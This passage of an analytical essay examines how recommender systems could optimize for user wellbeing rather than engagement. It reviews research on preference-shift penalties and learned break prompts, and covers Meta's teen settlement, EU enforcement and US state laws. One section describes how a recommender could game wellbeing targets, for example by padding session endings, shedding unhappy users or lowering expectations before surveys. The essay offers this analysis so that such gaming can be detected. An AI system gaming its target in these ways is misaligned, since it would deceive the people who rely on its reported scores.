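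The value of what people would do otherwise is the hardest number to get. Anwar and colleagues suggest estimating it with short surveys. A company would be tempted to assume that its users would only be gambling or scrolling elsewhere, since that assumption justifies keeping them. The model also treats enrichment as fixed, so it leaves out boredom and habit. It suits films better than social feeds, where people see a post before they can decide whether to choose it.

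Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose rules for when a travel app should stay silent. One allows a recommendation only if

P(benefit − travel cost ≥ 0) ≥ α

where α is a chosen level of confidence. The other allows it only if the user's expected regret, compared with the best available alternative, is below a set limit. A notification system could use similar rules, with the interruption as the cost. The probability rule ignores how bad a bad outcome is, however. A message with a 90% chance of being worth one minute to the user and a 10% chance of costing them 30 passes at α = 0.8, though on average it costs them 2.1 minutes. The regret rule avoids this problem but assumes that the user could have found the best alternative.

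### Penalizing changes in taste

A recommender can also raise its score by giving people tastes that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, remove much of the gain by judging each recommendation by three sets of tastes:

objective = value by current tastes + ν₁ × value by original tastes + ν₂ × value by "natural" tastes

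Natural tastes are those the user would have developed with random recommendations. If the system changes what someone likes, its choices score well on the first term and badly on the others. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the size of the penalty. The experiments weight all three terms equally.

The table shows the results for simulated users, each followed for ten steps. (The sums differ slightly from the parts because of rounding.)

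| Recommender | Current tastes (engagement) | Original tastes | Natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement from content that had no value by users' original tastes. The penalty fixed that but cut engagement by 30%, more than the "slight" loss the paper describes. The jump in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalized system was trained on the same three terms that make up the sum. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which manipulation would increase engagement.

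A real platform can't observe tastes and would have to estimate them from behavior. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the estimates ranked the systems correctly, with the penalized system still well ahead. But the estimates understated how badly an unpenalized system trained on simulated users did, giving it a sum of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

The penalty also discourages welcome changes in taste. Someone who discovers gardening through a feed has moved away from both their original tastes and the tastes that random videos would have given them. The penalty doesn't cover mood either, so a system could make people miserable and still avoid the penalty, as long as it didn't change what they like.

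### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022) generalize the gardening objection in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They argue that some people welcome the changes a recommender causes in their preferences, and that only people's preferences about their own preferences can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. For example, a person may enjoy a trashy show but wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them.

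They propose that the system predict how a recommendation would change someone and ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. The system could also show users its guesses about what they like, and let them say whether a recent burst of musicals was a new interest or an accident. They report no experiment, and asking before every video would be too intrusive. A short list of wishes that people write when they join, such as "less celebrity gossip" or "get me into jazz", might provide most of the same benefit.

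Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could get around this by changing users' wishes. A platform can make that harder by asking users about their wishes outside the app and by waiting a few days before acting on any request for more of something they had wanted to avoid.

### Two recommenders that pull in opposite directions

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, divide recommendation between two modules. One gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user refuses. The other gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use. The simulated users act partly from habit and partly by planning ahead.

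When the system maximized only engagement, most users who found nearly all the content addictive became addicted. Adding the opposed module made use more balanced, but over time many people left the platform. Letting each module learn from the other's feedback made balanced use more stable, and this approach also worked when the number of content options rose from 4 to 16.

Livella and colleagues used only synthetic users, and some of the simulated addiction persisted under difficult conditions. The reward for avoidance is also crude, because the second module gets a point both when a lonely person skips a friend's message and when someone goes to bed on time.

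### Training on survey answers

A platform can also train a model to predict survey answers, as Facebook does with its "worth your time" surveys, and add the predictions to the ranking score. Milli and colleagues' Twitter experiment is encouraging because people felt better after reading tweets in the order they said they wanted, but that order was based on their actual answers about each tweet rather than a model's predictions.

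The guess comes largely from clicks and viewing time, so the model may just learn that people value what they click on. Its accuracy can also fall once the ranker starts promoting high-scoring items, because items the model overrates then appear more often in the feed. The remedy is fresh surveys, but Kleinberg and colleagues note that platforms have orders of magnitude less data on satisfaction than on engagement. They suggest using surveys to find out which kinds of content have engagement that is a reliable guide to satisfaction. If changes that raise engagement with one kind of content also tend to raise satisfaction, the platform can keep optimizing engagement for it. If satisfaction falls, the platform should rely on engagement less.

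### Putting a price on a good mood

Any objective that mixes engagement with welfare needs an exchange rate between them. In the two-mood example, provoking content earns more minutes over many sessions because people stay longer when they feel low. Let each session that begins in a good mood earn a bonus of w minutes. Neutral content keeps users in a good mood for 80% of sessions and provoking content for 29%, so the long-run scores are

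neutral: 13.6 + 0.80w

provoking: 17.1 + 0.29w

Neutral content becomes the better choice once the bonus w exceeds about 6.9 minutes, because switching to it reduces use by that much for every extra session that begins in a good mood. A system that discounts future use more heavily needs a smaller bonus, because it gives less weight to the long sessions that low moods bring. At γ = 0.4, about 0.2 minutes is enough.

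Measurement error increases the bonus needed. If the survey records a quarter of good moods as low and a quarter of low moods as good, it captures only half of the true difference between the two kinds of content, so the bonus has to be twice as large, about 13.8 minutes. A company that set w at 8, which would be enough without measurement error, would still have a system that provokes people.

### How a system can game a wellbeing target

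A recommender trained on wellbeing scores will learn to raise those scores, which it can do without improving people's lives.

People's ratings of an experience can improve even as the experience gets worse. Kahneman and colleagues describe a trial of 682 colonoscopy patients in which doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer than necessary for a random half. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what came before, and that group remembered the procedure more favorably. A feed trained on end-of-session ratings could similarly add ten minutes of gentle clips to an upsetting hour, which would raise the rating but keep the person up later.

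A system can also raise average welfare by losing its unhappy users, so the objective has to count everyone who started using it. Livella and colleagues' opposed module has a related flaw, because it is rewarded when people stay away, whether or not they are happier elsewhere.

Lowering expectations is harder to spot. In the moving-baseline model, suppose expectations move halfway towards each new item. A user with a baseline of 0.8 gets six items, and the platform surveys the user about only the last three.

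| Schedule | Enjoyment, first three items | Enjoyment, last three items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good content throughout | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Bad content, then good | −1.40 | 1.58 | 0.18 |

The second schedule gets a far better survey result but leaves the user with less than half the total enjoyment. Surveying people at random times removes this advantage. A company should also keep at least one measure of wellbeing that the recommender never trains on, and compare users with a long-run holdout group. If the training score rises while the independent measure stays flat, the system is probably raising the score without improving wellbeing.

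### Paternalism

Most of these methods prioritize the reflective self's preferences, a choice that needs justification. Someone may say in a survey that they want more documentaries because it sounds respectable, but then enjoy watching videos of skateboard falls. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model, without proving it, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones.

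Engagement ranking isn't neutral either, so the objection is weaker than it seems. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a host who sees an empty bowl of chips and refills it. Some guests would rather the host put the bowl somewhere else. Whatever the host does will affect how much they eat, so it makes sense to ask them what they prefer.

How a system helps also matters. Recommending a dull video so that a student gives up and goes back to studying might well improve the student's evening, but it deceives the student about what the platform offers. Showing the message "You said you wanted to study tonight" is more honest, and the student can overrule it. The case for acting without asking is stronger for children and for people who have said they want to quit.

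### What it costs

Helping users does not always reduce engagement. Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021), in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, report an experiment at Meta on a large video recommender. They theorize that people drift slightly towards what they see and like, so a mild interest in some kind of content can grow until it dominates the feed. The team demoted videos with borderline nudity for users who had consistently seen a lot of them. These users saw fewer such videos, and overall engagement rose by 2%.

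Bhagat and colleagues call this a positive effect on the user experience, but they report engagement, not how users felt. The experiment shows that the old ranking wasn't the best one even for engagement, so it could be improved without losing any. It doesn't show that a wellbeing objective would pay for itself. A company can be expected to make the profitable changes first, and the remaining ones will cost it money.

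The models give some idea of how much engagement a company would lose. In the two-mood example, neutral content brings 21% fewer minutes per session than provoking content, and Carroll and colleagues' penalized system got 30% less engagement than the unpenalized long-horizon system. Both comparisons assume that users never leave. If unhappy users do leave, the company may recover the lost engagement over time by keeping more of them. If they stay, it won't, and it may lose advertising revenue to a rival that doesn't accept the same loss. Regulators could reduce that competitive pressure by requiring every large platform to disclose its equivalent of w, the number of minutes it will give up for a session in a good mood.

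## Limiting when and how long people use a platform

A rule about hours is easier to enforce than a rule about w, which would need an agreed measure of a good mood. A company could dispute the survey and the sample for years. An inspector with a test phone and a teenager's account can check whether Instagram opens at 12:05 a.m., without reading any code or judging what makes a good life. The limit also holds whatever the next model learns. But it treats an hour of posts that make a girl miserable the same as an hour of posts she is glad to have seen.

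### What Meta agreed to

Meta's settlement with the US states relies mostly on limits of this kind. The court has approved it: Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the final judgment on August 26, 2026, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). Meta admits no wrongdoing. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) goes through the court documents term by term. For users aged 13 to 17, the defaults are:

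- two hours of use a day, added up across Meta's platforms
- no access from midnight to 6 a.m.
- no push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays between mid-August and mid-June
- pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use
- no counts of likes or reactions, on their own posts or anyone else's

IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that the two-hour limit is a hard cap rather than a warning. Only a parent can loosen it. Teenagers can choose a feed that shows posts from accounts they follow, newest first. Meta must offer them this feed within 10 days of identifying a new teen account and every 90 days after that, without preselecting an answer. Autoplay stays on unless teenagers or their parents turn it off.

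Meta must have the pauses and the feed option in place by late December 2026, and the daily limit and night block about two months later. None of these were required yet in early December.

Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two-hour limit, so a teenager who has reached it can still do both. Meta isn't allowed to pad videos to reach that length, or to suggest messaging or long videos to someone who has just hit the limit. Teenagers can also message friends overnight, although they won't be notified of replies.

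The limits protect only users Meta recognizes as teenagers. The daily limit will start about six months before Meta's one-year deadline for adopting its new system for estimating ages. Even after Meta adopts it, the system may wrongly classify up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults if Meta uses commercial methods, or up to 14% at first if it uses its own.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor can see raw data and internal documents, and that Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. So parents may never learn whether the limits helped.

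### Stricter limits if rivals join

The agreement's second phase begins only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all take on equivalent obligations. They can do so by signing an agreement with a state, by coming under a law that requires the same, or by adopting the rules voluntarily and passing an independent audit.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Meta's platforms | One hour per app, and two hours in total |
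| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration | Five years | Up to the end of the ten-year term |

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the stricter limit as one hour. This is right for a teenager who uses only Instagram, but one who also uses Facebook would still get two hours.

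About $12.2 billion of the money is guaranteed over ten years. Another $5 billion depends on the rivals accepting the time limits and the most profitable of them making comparable payments. If that never happens, Meta keeps the $5 billion. (The often-quoted total of $18 billion includes a separate deal with Texas, as AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains. The Texas deal is worth more than $1 billion and has similar limits, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture*.)

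Meta is urging its rivals to join the agreement. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), the company argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". That is probably true, but Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, notes that if rivals joined, Meta would also avoid being the only large platform under these limits. The extra payments come to about $500 million a year, which is less than Meta's average daily advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

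### What a feed can still do in two hours

Neither PPC Land's account nor the states' summaries list a term that changes what Meta's ranking models optimize for when teenagers keep the usual feed. In ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026), Arturo Béjar, the former Facebook engineering director, compared the limit to allowing two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day. In the same article, Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay regretted that the settlement leaves recommendation algorithms on by default. The settlement also doesn't address infinite scroll, as Jennifer King of Stanford told Bansal and Hendrix.

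| Term | Pattern it limits | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications off at night and in school hours | Timing | A notification at 9:40 on a lonely evening |
| Night block | Timing | Ads that do best on bad evenings, until midnight |
| Two-hour limit | Pacing | Spacing out favorites so that a teenager uses all two hours every day |
| Pauses and notices | Pacing | Saving the most gripping posts for just after a pause |
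| Hidden like counts | Mood-shifting | Posts that make a girl feel worse about her looks |
| Non-personalized feed | Pacing and mood-shifting | Anything above, for those who don't choose it |

No term deals directly with people returning to a platform after they quit. If a boy quits Instagram, Meta can still send him notifications every afternoon, including at 4 p.m. on school days.

The evidence for hiding like counts is also weak, since Instagram's own experiment found no change in overall measures of wellbeing. A cap on time has a firmer basis, but it affects only heavy users and leaves Meta with an incentive to increase everyone else's use. Suppose that, of 100 teenagers, 60 use Instagram for 45 minutes a day, 30 for 100 minutes and 10 for four hours. A two-hour limit would cut the total from 8,100 minutes to 6,900. Meta could recover all the lost time by getting the 60 lightest users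 to stay 20 minutes longer, and they would barely reach the first pause. A/B tests scored on total time would favor any version that did this.

Adults get much less protection than teenagers. Meta told the Associated Press that adults can use versions of some controls, such as reminders about a daily limit, but can't opt into the full set of teen protections. Many would probably like to, judging by how long people in *Digital Addiction* kept their limits. If Meta suspects that a user it has classified as an adult is really a teenager, it must ask for another age check and treat anyone who refuses as a teenager. This may be the only way for an adult to have Instagram lock at midnight.

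### Whether limits and pauses work

Few people use optional tools. According to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026), the states accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, at the trial of promoting "Take a Break", a feature that nudges teenagers to close the app, even though very few teenagers used it. Making a limit the default solves that problem, but people can still dismiss the message, as most teenagers seem to have done with TikTok's 60-minute prompt. The limits in *Digital Addiction*, some of which were slower to override, reduced use much more.

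Meta's two-hour cap is stricter than either, because teenagers can't override it alone. It should considerably reduce the heaviest users' time on Meta's apps. Their total screen time will fall by less. If they move half of the saved time to other apps, as participants in *Digital Addiction* did, a teenager cut from four hours to two will spend one hour less on the phone.

A pause may work better before a session than in the middle of one. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023), Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen studied an app that makes people wait briefly when they open a chosen app, then asks whether they want to continue. Over six weeks, 280 users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open those apps. In the last week, they made 37% fewer attempts than in the first. The study had no control group, and its users had installed the tool because they wanted to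 cut down. A teenager who meets an unwanted pause after an hour of videos may react differently.

Messages that urge people to stop can backfire, as the celebrity bedtime clips in China did, probably because people's responses to them retrained the ranker. Meta should therefore keep responses to its pauses out of the training data, or at least test the effect of doing so.

Turning off notifications has mixed effects. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned 237 phone users in India to different notification schedules for two weeks. People who got their notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive and were in a better mood than those who got them as usual. People who got none saw few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something. The settlement's quiet hours fall between batching notifications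 and turning them off. On a school day, Meta can still send ordinary notifications from 7 to 8 a.m. and from 3 to 10 p.m., and the published terms don't prevent it from sending most of them right after 3 p.m.

None of these studies measured what a compulsory limit does to teenagers' wellbeing. Because the settlement's limits end when a user turns 18, researchers could compare people a few months below that age with people a few months above it, who should otherwise be much alike. They would need to record use of every app and ask about sleep as well as mood. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would take well over 6,300 people in each group, because some 17-year-olds will avoid the limits by having permissive parents or passing as adults. Meta plans to share data from consenting users with a new research foundation, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar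 settlement*, which could make such a study much cheaper.

### Learning when to suggest a break

The settlement's pauses come after the same number of minutes for everyone. Saig and Rosenfeld's method instead learns how often to suggest breaks to each user, with the aim of raising that user's long-run engagement. Solving their predator-and-prey model for the share of visits that should end in a break gives

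best share = 1 − 2 × (decay ÷ pull)

where pull is how strongly interest brings the user back and decay is how fast visits fall off without it. If the result is negative, the user should get no breaks.

A platform can't observe pull or decay directly, but it can work out their ratio by trying a few break frequencies and seeing where the visit rate settles. If answering 20% of visits with a break raises a user's visit rate by 14.6%, then in the model that user's decay must be a quarter of their pull, and the best share of visits to answer with a break is one half. A user whose visit rate drops in the same test needs fewer breaks or none.

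This is a clever way to learn a long-run effect from a few settings, and it gives the most breaks to the people with the strongest pull toward the app. However, the share of breaks that is best for the platform can be strange for the user. If pull is ten times decay, the formula recommends a break on 80% of visits. The user then sees 44% fewer items but opens the app 2.8 times as often, usually to find a message suggesting a break, which looks more like compulsive checking than rest.

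Saig and Rosenfeld tested the equations behind the extreme case only on simulated users, and real people would surely give up sooner. The case still matters for the settlement because Meta keeps some discretion over how it redesigns its pauses. An auditor should ask which measure Meta uses to choose between two designs. If Meta uses next-day visits, the pauses could become another way of pacing use. The auditor could look for this problem in the separate figures Meta must provide for teenagers who average more than 60 and more than 90 minutes a day.

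### European rules on exploitation

Some laws target exploitation itself. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts the person's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It has been in force since February 2025, and violations can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

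One feature of the ban suits learned patterns well. Distorting behavior can be either the system's objective or merely its effect, so a regulator doesn't have to find a memo in which somebody planned it. But a bad evening is not a vulnerability on the list. A 14-year-old is covered by age, and a gambler deep in debt might be covered by economic situation, while a healthy adult who feels lonely on a Thursday probably isn't. (The Act separately bans manipulative and deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, whoever the victim is.)

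The Act's threshold of significant harm would exclude the small average effects that experiments on feeds have found. A large loss of wellbeing concentrated in a tenth of users could well qualify, especially as the preamble includes harm that builds up over time. A regulator would need results for that group, and only the platform is likely to have them.

The Digital Services Act is easier to apply to advertising. It bans ads based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. If Facebook used a girl's deleted selfie to choose a makeup ad, it would break this rule in the EU whether or not the ad harmed her. For adults, the Act bans only ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health data, and it is unclear whether a guess about someone's mood counts.

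The European Commission has also used the Act's duty to assess and reduce risks to wellbeing to challenge addictive design. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach in February 2026 because features such as infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". PPC Land reports that in July the Commission issued preliminary findings on Meta that named infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications.

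A third case, against TikTok, comes closest to addressing the ranking objective. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported the case on November 6, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* confirms that it concerns the recommender system. The worry is that the feed shows people who are already struggling more and more content that harms their mental health. Dittmer's *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026) reports that the Commission is concerned about vulnerable adults as well as young people, which makes this case broader than the American settlement. The article cites two Amnesty International studies in which the feed drew children who watched videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. Such studies can show what a feed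 recommends, but they don't measure how much worse it makes a child feel.

The Commission may not need to prove significant harm to an identifiable person. It accuses TikTok of failing to assess and reduce the risk adequately, which is easier to prove. A company that has never measured how its feed affects people's moods would find it hard to argue that it has assessed the risk.

None of these three findings is final. TikTok and Meta can respond, and the Commission can then issue a decision and a fine. *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book* (McNeil, 2026) describes this process in another TikTok case, over the privacy of minors' accounts. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for sales of $186 billion in 2025, so at the Act's 6% maximum its fine could reach about $11 billion. That is close to the guaranteed part of Meta's settlement, but the Commission can also require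 design changes.

The planned Digital Fairness Act would go further by bringing addictive design and unfair personalization under consumer law, which protects adults too. In its work program, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act won't bind any platform soon.

### American state laws and their critics

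Several US states have passed laws to restrict feeds. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in 2024, bans platforms from showing under-18s personalized feeds, or notifying them about those feeds between midnight and 6 a.m., without a parent's consent. The state's attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025, and the law takes effect 180 days after the rules are final. California passed a similar law in 2024. Virginia passed a law in 2025 that sets a default limit of one hour a day for under-16s, and NetChoice, a trade group for large internet companies, sued to block it before it took effect.

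NetChoice also challenged the California law, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand, including the restrictions on feeds. The court blocked the rule on hiding like counts because it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Meta has now agreed to hide them anyway. One criticism of the settlement that Calvert lists is that states may be getting by agreement what they could never impose by law. Meta had lawyers and chose to sign, but teenagers who want to see the counts had no say.

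Time limits and ranking rules raise different free-speech problems. A daily limit doesn't favor one opinion over another, but it cuts off everything on the app, including support groups and election news. A ranking rule leaves all of that available, but it may interfere with the platform's choice of what to promote. The US Supreme Court treated such choices as expression in 2024, but it left open whether this protection extends to feeds that respond only to how users behave, which is the most important question for engagement optimizers.

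Section 230, a federal law that gives platforms some protection from liability for what their users post, has also become a smaller legal obstacle. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the law doesn't automatically block claims about how a company designs its own product, according to *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026).

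The privacy objection applies to any rule that treats minors differently, because a platform can't identify teenagers without also checking adults' ages. Under the settlement, Meta must estimate the age of every user in the participating states, and it may use device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses to link a teenager's accounts. Meta must delete data collected only for age checks when it no longer needs them. Somebody who uses Instagram under a false name to hide from a violent partner still has reason to worry about handing over a face scan.

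Giving every user the same protections would avoid the age checks. A platform could offer everyone a hard daily limit, a night block and a way to stop all win-back messages, and let people turn them on when they are feeling fine. That would also help the woman who deleted her app's shortcut on Sunday. The settlement's quiet hours wouldn't have protected her even if she had been 16, because her notification came 20 minutes before they began.
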